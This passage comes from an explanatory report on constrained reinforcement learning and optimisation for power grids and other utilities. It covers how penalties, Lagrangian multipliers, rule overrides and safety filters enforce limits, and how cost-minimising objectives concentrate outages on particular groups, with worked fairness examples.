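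A penalty doesn't guarantee that the controller stays within the limit. If training works perfectly, the controller breaches the limit only when avoiding the breach would reduce the rest of its reward by more than the penalty.

Whether a penalty enforces a limit exactly also depends on its shape. Let $s$ be the shortfall in pressure, and suppose each unit of shortfall saves $c$ in electricity. With a penalty of $\rho s$, any $\rho$ above $c$ makes zero shortfall optimal. With a penalty of $\rho s^2$, the controller minimises $\rho s^2-cs$, and the optimal shortfall is $c/(2\rho)$, which shrinks as $\rho$ grows but never reaches zero. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained learning, gives the general result that a smooth penalty typically reproduces the original limit exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity. A finite coefficient is enough only for certain kinked penalties, and under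 further conditions. The squared discomfort term in the heating example kept both houses tolerably warm, but a penalty of that shape would typically allow some violation of a strict limit.

Making the penalty very large causes problems in training, because the algorithm uses a sample of runs to estimate which actions helped. If a breach subtracts 10,000 points and everything else changes the return by 10, the estimate depends mostly on how many breaches the sample happens to contain. According to *CSPO*, large penalty coefficients make the updates noisier and can leave the policy overcautious. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) tested five penalty strengths from 100 to 1,000 and found that the controller's compliance with its limits didn't steadily improve as the penalty increased.

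### Constraints let training find the price

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the limit out of the reward. At each step the simulator returns a reward $r_t$ and, separately, a cost $c_t$, such as 1 for every overloaded line. Training then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\right]\le\tau$$

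where $\tau$ is the threshold. An operator can now ask for at most two overloads per episode without first deciding what an overload is worth in money.

Most learning algorithms can't handle this problem directly, so researchers convert it into a single objective called the Lagrangian. Writing $J_R$ for the expected return and $J_C$ for the expected total cost:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-\tau\bigr)$$

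For any fixed $\lambda$ this is just a penalty again. The difference is that training adjusts $\lambda$, the multiplier, after each round of practice:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-\tau)\bigr)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while costs exceed the threshold, which increases the penalty for breaches, and falls once costs are well below the threshold. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". The step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes.

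Suppose the threshold is 2 overloads per episode, $\eta$ is 0.1, and avoiding overloads gives a higher penalized return only when $\lambda$ is above 3.5. The policy starts with 12 overloads per episode, so $\lambda$ rises by 1 per round and passes 3.5 in the fourth round. The policy then avoids every overload, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.2 per round until it reaches 3.4, when the overloads return. From then on, training repeats a six-round cycle in which one round with 12 overloads per episode raises $\lambda$ to 4.4 and five rounds without any bring it back to 3.4. The average over the cycle is exactly 2 overloads per episode, but the policy at the end of training has either 12 or none.

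Real policies change more gradually than this, but according to the textbook they can still oscillate in the same way, with continued breaches if $\lambda$ reacts too slowly and an overcautious policy if $\lambda$ reacts too strongly. To reduce this oscillation, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020 that the multiplier also respond to the current size of the breach and how fast it is changing.

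Even so, there are good reasons to prefer a constraint to a fixed penalty. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a badly chosen penalty changes the problem being solved, whereas a badly chosen $\eta$ only leads to a poor solution of the right one. In one of its experiments, no penalty coefficient in a range spanning six orders of magnitude achieved the intended target. The closest one that respected the limit gave 74% accuracy, against 84% for the Lagrangian method. These results come from deep learning in general, and grid control is harder because the policy's actions determine which situations it trains on.

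### A limit on the average is a weak limit

The constraint above applies to an expected total, so it does not limit how many overloads occur in any single episode. A controller that averages two overload steps per episode could have two in every episode, or none in 49 episodes and 100 in the fiftieth, and would satisfy the constraint equally well either way. If an episode is a month, as in RL2Grid, the second pattern puts all the overloads from about four years into one month. Discounting loosens the limit further because later overloads count less, so a controller can comply by delaying them.

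A designer can partly close this gap by redefining the cost. If an episode costs 1 when it has more than ten overload steps and 0 otherwise, a threshold of 0.01 allows at most one such episode in a hundred, and the controller with the terrible month exceeds it. But rare events are hard to learn from. When 1% of episodes are bad, about four in five batches of twenty episodes contain no bad episodes, and the multiplier falls after each of those batches.

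Another approach gives every state its own multiplier, so that breaches are penalized more heavily in states close to danger. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to supply these multipliers. Training such a network tends to be unstable, because the multipliers respond late to breaches and then overshoot. The paper adds a squared penalty, which takes effect immediately and can help steady the multipliers, even though it would not reliably prevent breaches on its own.

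### Two tests on simulated grids

Marchesini and colleagues worked with grid operators to write two constraints for RL2Grid. The load-shedding-and-islanding constraint adds 1 for any step at which generation falls short of demand, and 1 if part of the network has been cut off from the rest. Its threshold is zero. The line-overload constraint adds 1 at each step for each line above its thermal limit and 1 for each line that the automatic protections have disconnected, and the total over all steps must stay below a threshold. Lines disconnected by planned maintenance or the opponent's attacks don't count. Because a disconnected line keeps adding to the total, the controller can't improve its score by letting an overloaded line disconnect, as it can under the margin reward.

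The appendix swaps the two thresholds, giving 0 for overloads and 50 for load shedding and islanding. This is probably a mistake, because the first load-shedding or islanding event ends the episode at a cost of at most 2, so a threshold of 50 would have no effect. If the appendix is right about overloads, the controller had to avoid them for an entire month.

Marchesini and colleagues tested the constraints on the 14-substation grid with 50 switching actions. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves the policy in small, bounded steps, and a Lagrangian version of it. Plain PPO kept the grid running for 74% of the month on average. The constrained controllers failed to control the grid effectively and still frequently exceeded their thresholds. In training curves from five runs per method, they overloaded the lines even more than unconstrained controllers did.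 The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the task.

An untrained controller breaches the limit with almost everything it tries, so the multiplier rises and, according to RL2Grid, can grow without bound. The reward then has little influence on what the policy learns. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* (2025), Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini similarly argue that constraints hinder exploration. They recorded the states in which a controller was prone to unsafe actions and restarted some training episodes from those states, doing so less often as training went on. This improved the trade-off between reward and breaches for Lagrangian versions of two algorithms. The result fits the idea that constrained controllers need more practice near the limit, though the grid had only six substations and the controllers adjusted generation instead of switching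 lines.

The overload constraint may also have contributed to the short survival times, because it adds up overloads over the whole run. A controller that lets the grid collapse within an hour, with two lines overloaded throughout, accumulates a total of 24. One that runs the grid for a month with one line overloaded 1% of the time accumulates 86. With a threshold of 50, only the controller that lets the grid collapse satisfies the constraint. Limiting the share of steps with an overload, instead of the number, would remove this incentive. But this incentive wouldn't explain why the overloads themselves got worse.

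A more recent experiment, in *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), had a much better result. Every half hour for a day, a controller chose which of a grid's 54 generators to run and how hard. The grid had 118 connection points, and the demand data was British. The reward was the negative of operating cost, and the constraints covered line overloads and shortfalls in reserve capacity.

Plain PPO, with no term for the limits in its reward, ran the system for £1.58 million a day, but it overloaded lines in 36% of cases and fell short on reserves in 7%. The Lagrangian version eliminated the reserve shortfalls and cut the overload rate to 6%, but cost £3.50 million a day. A simple rule that switches on the cheapest generators first and ignores line limits cost £2.89 million a day.

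The researchers also tested both controllers under harder conditions than in training. The table gives the share of cases with an overloaded line.

| Conditions | PPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 6% |
| Line limits cut to 85% | 49% | 16% |
| Demand up 15% | 41% | 9% |

The constraint changed behaviour a great deal, and reserves held up even under stress, but it did not strictly enforce the line limit. The comparison also somewhat overstates the multiplier's benefit, because the alternative had no penalty, and most designers would include at least that.

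Several differences from RL2Grid could explain why the multiplier helped here. An episode has 48 steps, compared with about 8,640 in RL2Grid, so it is much easier to tell which decision caused a breach. A solver computes feasible flows at each step, which leaves the learned policy less to do. The controller can also meet the reserve limit directly, though expensively, by running more generators. Longer and more complicated tasks are still a problem. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini et al., 2026) divides control of a grid among several learned controllers and reports that current methods struggle with conditions that include hard physical limits.

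### Rules that overrule the policy

RL2Grid's hand-written rules improved survival far more than its constraints did. The 95% rule described earlier, called the "idle" rule, lets the learned policy act only above that threshold. A second rule does the same but, below the threshold, restores the grid's original layout one substation at a time, as operators do under normal conditions.

Besides PPO, the researchers tried a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the policy for varying its actions. The table shows survival rates on the 14-substation grid, with 1 meaning that the grid survived a full month.

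| Algorithm | No rule | Idle rule | Restoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| PPO | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SAC | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

With rules added and the reward unchanged, DQN ran the grid for most of the month instead of losing it within about two days. The controllers with rules also had less training, since checking the rules took up part of the 48 hours of computing time. The rules probably helped because most switching on a healthy grid is unnecessary and some is harmful. An untrained policy that is allowed to act every five minutes has 8,640 chances to do damage over the month, and the rule removes most of them.

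On the grids with 36 and 118 substations, survival without a rule ranged from 0.01 to 0.15. The idle rule raised it to between 0.10 and 0.19, and the restoring rule to between 0.13 and 0.29. Restoring did better than idling in all nine comparisons on these grids. Marchesini and colleagues remark that idling works better, but this is true only of the small grid. Perhaps without restoring, a large grid ends up in layouts from which the policy can't recover.

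A fixed rule guarantees only what it states. The idle rule stops the controller from switching anything while the lines are below 95%, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay there. It also prevents the policy from preparing. If a storm is approaching and the busiest lines are at 90%, the policy can't rearrange the grid until one of them passes the threshold, and by then a line may already be down.

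Other successful grid controllers also rely on added structure. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that these controllers typically shrink the set of actions in advance, simulate candidate actions before choosing one, or split the decision into levels. Their success is therefore probably due to this structure rather than to their reward.

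### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A safety filter, also called a shield, checks each action as the policy proposes it. The filter predicts the result with a model of the grid. If the prediction breaches a limit, it substitutes the closest action that doesn't:

$$a_t=\arg\min_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s_t)} d(a,\tilde a_t),\qquad A_{\text{safe}}(s_t)=\left\{a:\ \max_\ell\hat\rho_\ell(s_t,a)\le\rho^{\max}\right\}$$

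Here $\tilde a_t$ is the policy's proposal, $\hat\rho_\ell$ is the predicted loading of line $\ell$, $\rho^{\max}$ is the highest loading allowed, and $d$ measures the distance between two actions. Engineers call this a projection onto the safe set. Unlike a constraint used in training, it applies at every step to every policy, even a badly trained one. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025), a survey of safe learning for power systems, describes run-time methods that provide formal guarantees, but lists large systems and uncertainty among the remaining difficulties.

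A safety filter's guarantee holds only if a safe action is available, the model is right, and predicting one step ahead is enough. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a filter on the 14-substation grid after disconnecting a line. In twenty episodes of up to 200 steps, a learned policy survived an average of 50 steps without the filter and 158 with it. The filter was supposed to block any action predicted to load a line above 98%, but peak loading still averaged 114% with the filter, compared with 121% without it.

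After an outage, there may be no action that brings every line within its limit, so a filter has no safe action to substitute. Malik's controllers could only disconnect a line or do nothing. The main text describes replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, but according to the appendix, the filter defaulted to doing nothing whenever it rejected a proposal, which doesn't help a line that is already overloaded. A version with a second decision level that chose from a preset list of safe topology changes survived all 200 steps, with peak line loading averaging 85%. The filter intervened in that version only about once every four episodes, so the preset list probably accounts for most of that result.

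These results deserve caution because the paper is a single-author preprint, its longest episodes cover less than 17 hours, and its text still contains an instruction to insert the figures. In its test on a larger grid, the policy without a filter also survived every step.

Malik's filter made its predictions with the same simulator that stood in for the grid, an advantage no real filter would have. Suppose a real filter's model omits an outage on one line, while another line carries 102 megawatts against a limit of 100. The model predicts that moving 10 megawatts of generation from one power station to another will reduce the flow on the overloaded line by 3 megawatts, to 99, so the filter approves the move. But the outage has changed the routes that power takes, and the move raises the flow by 2 megawatts, to 104. At the next step, the same error leads the filter to recommend moving more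 generation in the same direction.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes this failure for control systems in general. One version of its filter uses an approximate model of the system to work out which way to adjust an unsafe action. When the model doesn't match reality, the adjustment can go in the wrong direction. The alternative version learns directly from experience how safe each action is in each state. This makes the filter less sensitive to model errors, but it can carry over uncertainty from the randomised conditions it was trained in.

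The distance $d$ also deserves more attention. Suppose the controller can clear an overload either by curtailing a wind farm by 30 megawatts or by cutting off 8 megawatts of customers. Malik's formula counts how many controls change, so the two remedies are equally close to a proposal to do nothing. If $d$ were measured in megawatts, the filter would cut off the customers, since that is the smaller change. A filter that people regard as purely technical can therefore decide who loses supply, even if the reward puts a high value on keeping everyone connected.

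### What a pump controller can guarantee

Water engineers use versions of all these methods. In *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, a pump controller's objective is to meet as much of a town's demand as possible and to keep the risk of overflow low. Because both aims are in the objective, the controller can accept a small overflow risk in return for meeting more demand. Epanet, a standard program for modelling water networks, calculates the results.

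Conventional control offers a stronger guarantee. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) uses an optimiser with no learning. At each step, the optimiser plans several hours of pumping at the lowest electricity cost, and the plan must keep the tanks and pumps within their limits for every disturbance in a specified set. For example, if the set covers demand up to 20% above forecast, the limits hold for any pattern of demand within that range, provided the network model is accurate. They may not hold if a main bursts or firefighters open hydrants. A wider set covers more emergencies but raises the electricity cost, and if the set is too wide, no plan can satisfy every limit.

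*Optimizing Photovoltaic Panel Quantity for Water Distribution Networks* (2024) uses a softer method, also without learning. Its penalty rises exponentially as a tank's level approaches a limit, which keeps the planned level far enough inside the limit that a modest forecasting error doesn't cause a breach. This avoids the weakness of the squared penalty, which starts only once the limit is breached. But the controller limits only pump flow rates and tank levels, including an emergency reserve, and not pipe pressure, so it could keep every tank within its limits while homes on high ground had too little water pressure.

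## How system-wide totals place burdens on particular groups

A total such as fuel cost, energy losses or hours of overload doesn't show how much of it each person bears. A controller can therefore lower the total by burdening a few people heavily, and in some common cases this is the only way to reach the minimum.

### Two districts and a shortage

Consider a grid that is 60 megawatts (MW) short for one hour and has to disconnect customers. Two districts each use 100 MW. The operator values lost supply at $10 per kilowatt-hour in the first district and $9 in the second. Engineers call such a figure the value of lost load, or VoLL. It is the money value of a unit of electricity that customers wanted and did not get. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the cuts in MW, the operator's cost for the hour, in thousands of dollars, is

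$$10x_1+9x_2\quad\text{with}\quad x_1+x_2=60$$

Replacing $x_2$ with $60-x_1$ gives $540+x_1$. Each megawatt of the cut moved to the first district adds $1,000, so the cost is lowest when the second district takes all 60 MW. The second district then loses 60% of its supply while the first loses nothing, and the cost is $540,000. An even split would cost $570,000, about 5.6% more.

The second district would take the whole cut however small the gap between the two values. If they were $10 and $9.99, sharing the cut equally would cost only 0.05% more, but the second district would still take all of it. If a new survey then raised the second district's value to $10.01, the whole cut would move to the first. Until then, if there were ten shortages in a year, the second district would take the cut in all ten.

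This happens because the formula is linear, so the sixtieth megawatt cut from a district adds the same penalty as the first. If each additional megawatt added a larger penalty than the one before, the plan with the lowest total penalty would usually spread the cuts across districts.

The way outage costs change with duration can further concentrate outages on the same households. Ovaere, Heylen and colleagues (2016), in *How detailed value of lost load data impact power system reliability decisions*, note that the cost of an outage generally rises less than in proportion to its duration. If the first hour costs a household $10 and the second $6, leaving one household off for two hours costs $16, while having two households take turns, an hour each, costs $20. Electricity North West (2025), which runs the local network in north-west England, argues that VoLL leaves out some harms specific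 to long outages, and adds ten cost factors for households. If these added costs rise steeply enough after the first day, for example, taking turns becomes cheaper again.

A learned controller rewarded with the negative of this cost has the same objective as a conventional optimiser. It is less certain to find the exact minimum, because training noise can mask a difference of 5.6%.

### Where the value of lost load comes from

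One way to estimate VoLL is to ask customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, or accept as payment for enduring one, and divide the answer by the electricity they would have used. Matsubara, Mae and Matsuhashi (2025) surveyed Japanese households about a two-hour summer outage and estimated VoLL at 501 yen per kilowatt-hour with advance notice and 560 without. This 12% difference is slightly larger than the one that sent all 60 MW to the second district.

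Economists can also infer the value from what people already spend. A project in Delhi, described by the International Growth Centre, did this using households' purchases of batteries and diesel generators. Another method uses economic output. If a factory produces $5 of value per kilowatt-hour it uses, a missing kilowatt-hour costs about $5. For households, economists may put a price on lost leisure time, often using wages.

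All of these methods can value poorer households' losses less. People can't offer money they don't have, a family that can't afford a battery spends nothing on backup power, and an hour of a low-paid person's time counts for less. PSE Healthy Energy's *Equity in Energy Resilience Report* (2024) criticises VoLL for this reason, noting that estimates often draw on income and property values, so the same lost time or spoiled property automatically has a lower value in a poorer home.

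When people are asked what payment they would accept for an outage, their budget doesn't limit their answer, but someone short of money may settle for less. In a recent update of the British figure for the Energy Networks Association, the network companies' trade body, the consultancy NERA found that customers wanted less compensation for a short outage than in a 2011 study. NERA's possible reasons include cost-of-living pressure, battery-powered devices, better internet access and a more reliable supply. If living costs are part of the explanation, some of the fall in the value occurred without outages becoming less harmful.

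The headline British VoLL nevertheless hardly changed, from £23,575 to £23,271 per megawatt-hour, because the survey value is divided by electricity use, which also fell. NERA found that this division can mislead. Customers care more about avoiding an outage in winter than in summer, but they also use more electricity in winter, so the winter value per megawatt-hour is lower. A controller using these values to choose when to cut a given amount of energy would cut it in winter, when customers mind most.

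The same division affects households differently. Two households might each want £10 to put up with an hour's outage. If one would have used 2 kilowatt-hours and the other 0.5, their values are £5 and £20 per kilowatt-hour, so the controller disconnects the heavier user first. There is a good argument for this, since saving 1 MW means disconnecting 500 of the heavier users or 2,000 of the lighter ones. But heavy use may come from an old electric heater in a poorly insulated flat, and those 500 households would be disconnected first in every shortage.

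Defenders of VoLL reply that somebody has to decide how much reliability is worth buying. The SEM Committee (2023), which oversees the all-island electricity market in Ireland, argues that no system can be completely secure. It defines the efficient level of security as the point where one more unit costs as much as it is worth to customers, and VoLL measures that worth. Without such a figure, a planner would still have to choose how much to spend, and the value implied by that choice would be harder to challenge.

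Some network companies want more detailed values. National Grid concluded from one project that a single VoLL does not reflect customers' different needs. Electricity North West gives the example of two feeders (the lines that carry power from a substation to customers) serving the same number of homes. With a single VoLL, protecting either feeder from a ten-hour outage every five years is worth £72,000, however much their customers' needs differ. Separate values could direct investment to a street where many residents depend on electrical medical equipment.

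Businesses differ even more widely. Ecorys' *Determining the 'Value of Lost Load' of Electricity in the Netherlands* puts the average at about €69,000 per megawatt-hour, with roughly €20,000 for small and medium-sized industrial firms and more than €100,000 for transport companies.

The defence is most convincing for decisions about how much to spend on the grid as a whole. It is weaker when a controller has to choose which customers to disconnect, because that choice depends on differences between customers, some of which reflect what they can afford.

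### More detailed values on a simulated grid

Ovaere and colleagues tested what happens when a grid operator uses more detailed estimates of the value of lost load (VoLL). They used conventional optimisation, without learning, on a simulated grid with five nodes, or connection points. The operator minimised the expected cost of adjusting generation and disconnecting customers. In the first version, it used a single VoLL for everyone. In the second, it used the average VoLL at each node and could disconnect customers only by area. In the third, it could disconnect each type of customer separately, using that type's VoLL. The researchers repeated the test with survey values from Britain, Norway and the United States.

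The table gives results for two of the countries. The Gini coefficient measures inequality in the reliability of supply, from 0 if supply is equally reliable for everyone to nearly 1 if one small group has all the interruptions.

| Survey values | How the operator applied them | Cost saving | Gini | Average interruption per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | One value | – | 0.70 | 1.9 min |
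| Britain | By node | 3% | 0.82 | 1.9 min |
| Britain | By customer type | 9% | 0.74 | 1.9 min |
| Norway | One value | – | 0.66 | 1.9 min |
| Norway | By node | 20% | 0.81 | 6.3 min |
| Norway | By customer type | 43% | 0.75 | 27.9 min |

When the operator cut power by node, almost all interruptions fell on one node where homes account for 80% of demand, because homes have a lower value of lost load (VoLL) than businesses in surveys. With the British values, the few businesses at that node also lost power for 15 minutes a year, while customers at the other nodes had almost no interruptions. The operator used the average VoLL for the area, so the businesses' own high VoLL didn't protect them. A resident on a home ventilator would be unprotected for the same reason.

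The Norwegian results are more extreme. In the survey, VoLL was 5,000 kroner per megawatt-hour for homes and 192,000 for commercial customers. Because disconnecting homes cost so little by this measure, the operator saved money by taking fewer precautions and disconnecting them more often. Homes at one node lost power for an average of 128 minutes a year, while businesses at every node lost it for less than a tenth of a minute. Total interruptions rose almost fifteenfold, while costs as the operator measured them fell by 43%.

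But the distribution was already very unequal with a single value, and the US values gave a similar starting point of 0.68. The network's layout and the places where equipment tends to fail caused much of this inequality. Using values that varied by time of day and year, but were the same for everyone at any one time, saved 11% with the Norwegian data and did not increase inequality.

This comparison is between homes and businesses, not rich and poor, and it uses a very small grid of five nodes. Most transmission operators also follow the N-1 standard in daily operation and don't use VoLL. But some regulators give operators a reason to treat customers differently. Italy's quality rules for local networks set VoLL at €10,800 per megawatt-hour for homes and twice that for other customers. Ovaere and colleagues suggest that people might consider a less reliable supply fair if they paid sufficiently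 lower tariffs.

### Equal values in unequal places

Even when lost load is valued equally for everyone, the physics of the network still determines who loses power. Fang, Wang and Ding (2024), in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, simulated a grid with demand at 11 nodes, again with conventional optimisation. After the largest power station failed, the remaining stations could supply only 440 MW of the 518 MW that customers wanted. The simulation priced lost load at $500,000 per megawatt-hour for every customer.

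Because of line limits and energy losses, the optimiser cut supply at only three of the 11 nodes. One of them had a demand of about 30 MW and lost nearly all of its supply. If 3% more power has to leave the power station to reach a remote town, cutting 58.3 MW there covers a 60 MW shortage, so the optimiser cuts the town first. The network's layout determined which nodes had this slight disadvantage, and minimising a linear total turned it into an almost complete loss of supply. When Fang and colleagues required the optimiser to spread the cuts nearly evenly, the total cost rose by 1.27%, equivalent to about 1 MW of additional cuts.

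Location matters in another way for people with solar panels. A feeder in a residential street runs past one house after another. Wei, de Nijs and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Free Approach to Fair Solar PV Curtailment Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe its voltage with a simplified formula:

$$v_{h+1}=v_h-\frac{r\,p+x\,q}{v_0}$$

Here $v_h$ is the voltage at house $h$, $v_0$ is the voltage at the start of the feeder, and $p$ is the power flowing outward along the next section of cable. That section has resistance $r$ and reactance $x$, and $q$ is the reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work. Normally $p$ is positive and the voltage falls along the street. On a sunny afternoon, when the houses generate more than they use, $p$ is negative and the voltage rises from each house to the next.

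In a simple example, ignoring reactive power, five houses along a feeder each export 3 kilowatts. The voltage at the start of the feeder is 240 volts, and each section of cable has a resistance of 0.08 ohms. The first section carries all 15 kilowatts back towards the grid and raises the voltage by 5 volts. The next carries 12 kilowatts and adds 4 volts, and so on, which gives 245, 249, 252, 254 and 255 volts at the five houses. The upper limit, 5% above normal, is 252 volts. Only the last two houses exceed it, so only their inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, have to respond. These two households own the same equipment as their neighbours and are affected only because they live further along the cable.

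An optimiser that minimised total curtailment would also cut exports from the last house on the street. Power from that house passes through all five sections, so cutting its export by 1.8 kilowatts brings every voltage within the limit. The house then loses 60% of its exports and the others lose nothing. Reducing everybody's exports by 20% also works, but it wastes 3 kilowatts of solar power, two-thirds more than cutting only the last house's exports. Equal treatment therefore sacrifices much more here than in the shortage example, and the extra loss comes from physics, whatever values the operator assigns.

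Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that unfair curtailment costs Australian households between A$1.2 million and A$4.5 million a year. That total is small for a country with so many solar roofs, but it doesn't show how much individual households lose.

### Saving energy in draughty homes

A heating controller can burden some people more than others because of the condition of their homes. The controller in the earlier example balanced energy use against comfort in each house separately. A controller for a whole district may instead have to save a fixed amount of power at the evening peak and choose which homes' heating to turn down.

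Suppose a controller must cut heating demand by 100 kilowatts for three hours when it is 1°C outside and every home is at 21°C. An insulated home needs 4 kilowatts to stay warm and a draughty one needs 10, so the controller can switch off the heating in either 25 insulated homes or 10 draughty ones. If it minimises the number of homes it interrupts, it chooses the draughty ones.

Adding up discomfort across homes doesn't change the choice to switch off the draughty ones. Assume each home cools by one degree for every 10 kilowatt-hours of heat it loses. After three hours, the insulated homes have cooled by about 1.2 degrees each and the draughty ones by 2.8. The total across all affected homes is 29 degrees for the insulated group and 28 for the draughty group. These totals are almost the same because a home cools in proportion to the heating it loses, but the small difference favours switching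 off the draughty homes, whose residents each lose more than twice as much warmth. Some of them may be tenants who have no right to insulate the walls.

RAND's warning that AI might divert energy from such homes describes a possibility that its researchers did not measure. The essay containing the warning seems to draw on *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used a program called PyPSA to model the effects of AI applications on power systems. They separately listed risks, including unethical or illegal decisions by the AI model. Their simulations included heating and cooling control only for commercial and industrial buildings, so the results don't show whether a home controller would treat older houses worse. The arithmetic above shows why it might if its objective is a simple total. The outcome would also depend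 on how people live. A household that can afford to heat only one room has little energy use to cut, so the controller might leave it alone.

### Waiting at a side street

Traffic lights pose a similar problem, with waiting time in place of electricity. A common aim is to minimise the total delay of all vehicles. For example, a learned controller might lose one point per second for every stationary vehicle, with a discount factor of 0.99 per second. If one car is waiting to leave a side street, letting it out might hold up 15 cars on the main road for ten seconds each. After discounting, the controller would lose about 143 points by letting the car out, but only 100 by making it wait forever.

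The controller scores better by keeping a single driver on the side street waiting indefinitely. If a second car arrives behind the first, the penalty for waiting doubles to 200 points and the light should change, so a driver on a quiet side street may never get out while one on a busy side street does. With a discount factor of 0.999, the single car would get out too.

Pedestrians do even worse under this reward because it counts only vehicles. A crowd at the kerb adds nothing to the measured delay, and stopping traffic to let people cross always lowers the reward. Like the automated cars that a learned policy left on the slip road, pedestrians can wait a long time while the measured result improves. Traffic engineers normally prevent this with fixed rules, such as a maximum waiting time and a minimum crossing time. A learned controller needs the same rules or a reward that counts pedestrians,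 although counting every person equally would still favour the busier road.

### Unequal outages in practice

Real outages are harder to interpret than simulated ones because several causes act at once. During the winter storm of February 2021, the Texas grid operator ordered utilities to disconnect customers to prevent a collapse. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (Nazari, Varmazyari and colleagues, 2025) reports in its introduction that the storm's outages affected more than 4.5 million customers and hit low-income households disproportionately. It does not separate the deliberate outages from those caused by damaged equipment.

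Poorer districts can bear more of the power cuts even when the objective doesn't rank customers by wealth. Utilities usually try to spare feeders that supply hospitals and other essential services, so everyone else on those feeders keeps their power too. If a poorer district has no hospital, its residents take more of the cuts. Outages of the same length can also do more harm to people in poorly insulated homes, which get colder.

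Outage burdens also vary by location. Fang and colleagues show that average interruptions in North Dakota lasted several times longer than in some other US states, but we can't tell from this whether operators there were pursuing a different objective. To measure the objective's effect, an analyst would have to repeat the same shortage on the same network with a different rule for choosing whose power to cut, as Ovaere and colleagues did in simulation.

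A change in regulation can come close to such a test. Delhi's regulators began requiring electricity distribution companies to compensate customers for power cuts. According to the International Growth Centre, the regulatory changes altered how often cuts happened, how long they lasted and when they came, and researchers used that variation to study what households would pay for a better supply. No learned controller was involved, but the companies had a new cost to consider when deciding whose power to cut, while the local wires stayed the same.

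## Ways to write fairness into the objective

In the shortage described earlier, a grid operator had to cut 60 megawatts (MW) from two districts, and valued their lost supply at $10 and $9 per kilowatt-hour. Minimising the total cost put the whole cut on the second district. A simple way to spread the cut is to square each district's share before adding them up, so that the operator minimises

$$10x_1^2+9x_2^2\quad\text{with}\quad x_1+x_2=60$$

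Cutting slightly more from the first district now adds $20x_1$ per megawatt to this sum, and doing so in the second adds $18x_2$. If one figure is higher, moving some of the cut from that district to the other lowers the sum. The best split therefore makes the two figures equal, cutting about 28.4 MW from the first district and 31.6 MW from the second.

In the original dollars, this split costs about $568,000, which is 5.3% more than the minimum. It is also much less sensitive to small errors in the values. Raising the second district's value from $9.99 to $10.01 now moves only 0.03 MW of the cut, whereas it moved the whole cut under the linear cost.

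If the operator raises each cut to another power $p$, the best split satisfies $x_1/x_2=(9/10)^{1/(p-1)}$. The first district loses 15.5 MW with $p=1.1$ and 29.8 MW with $p=10$. The choice of exponent is a judgment about fairness, not an estimate of harm, since the cost of an outage generally rises less than proportionally with its length.

### What to equalise

Squaring the cuts pushes the districts towards losing the same number of megawatts, which makes sense only if they are similar. Suppose the first district uses 100 MW and the second uses 50. A 60 MW shortage then looks different under three common standards:

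| Standard | First district loses | Second district loses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 30 MW (30%) | 30 MW (60%) |
| Equal proportions | 40 MW (40%) | 20 MW (40%) |
| Equal remaining supply | 55 MW (55%) | 5 MW (10%) |

If $d_i$ is a district's demand and $x_i$ is its cut, a fairness standard can equalise the cuts $x_i$, the proportional cuts $x_i/d_i$ or the remaining supply $d_i-x_i$. Equal proportional cuts seem natural if one district has higher demand than another because it has twice as many people. If both have the same population and the first uses more electricity for swimming pools, there is a better case for equal remaining supply. But the first district may use more because its homes have old electric heaters, and then equal remaining supply would leave its residents cold. The demand figures are identical in all these cases, so the designer has to find out why the districts'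 demand differs.

A network's lines and power stations often make exactly equal burdens impossible, so designers usually minimise the largest burden, for example the highest value of $x_i/d_i$.

### Between the total and the worst-off

Helping the worst-off person can leave others much worse off. For example, two houses may share a cable whose voltage limits how much solar power they can export. The far house's power travels twice as far, so each kilowatt-hour it exports uses twice as much of the available voltage range. Suppose the limit is $u_1+2u_2=9$ kilowatt-hours, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the near and far houses' exports.

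Alpha-fairness is a family of objectives with one adjustable number, $\alpha$:

$$\max\ \sum_i\frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},\qquad\text{or}\quad\max\ \sum_i\log u_i\quad\text{when }\alpha=1$$

With $\alpha=0$, the objective is the plain total of the $u_i$. As $\alpha$ rises, an extra unit counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, only the smallest $u_i$ matters, and the objective becomes max-min fairness, $\max\min_i u_i$.

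| Objective | Near house exports | Far house exports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$ (total) | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| $\alpha=1$ | 4.5 | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| $\alpha=2$ | 3.7 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Max-min | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

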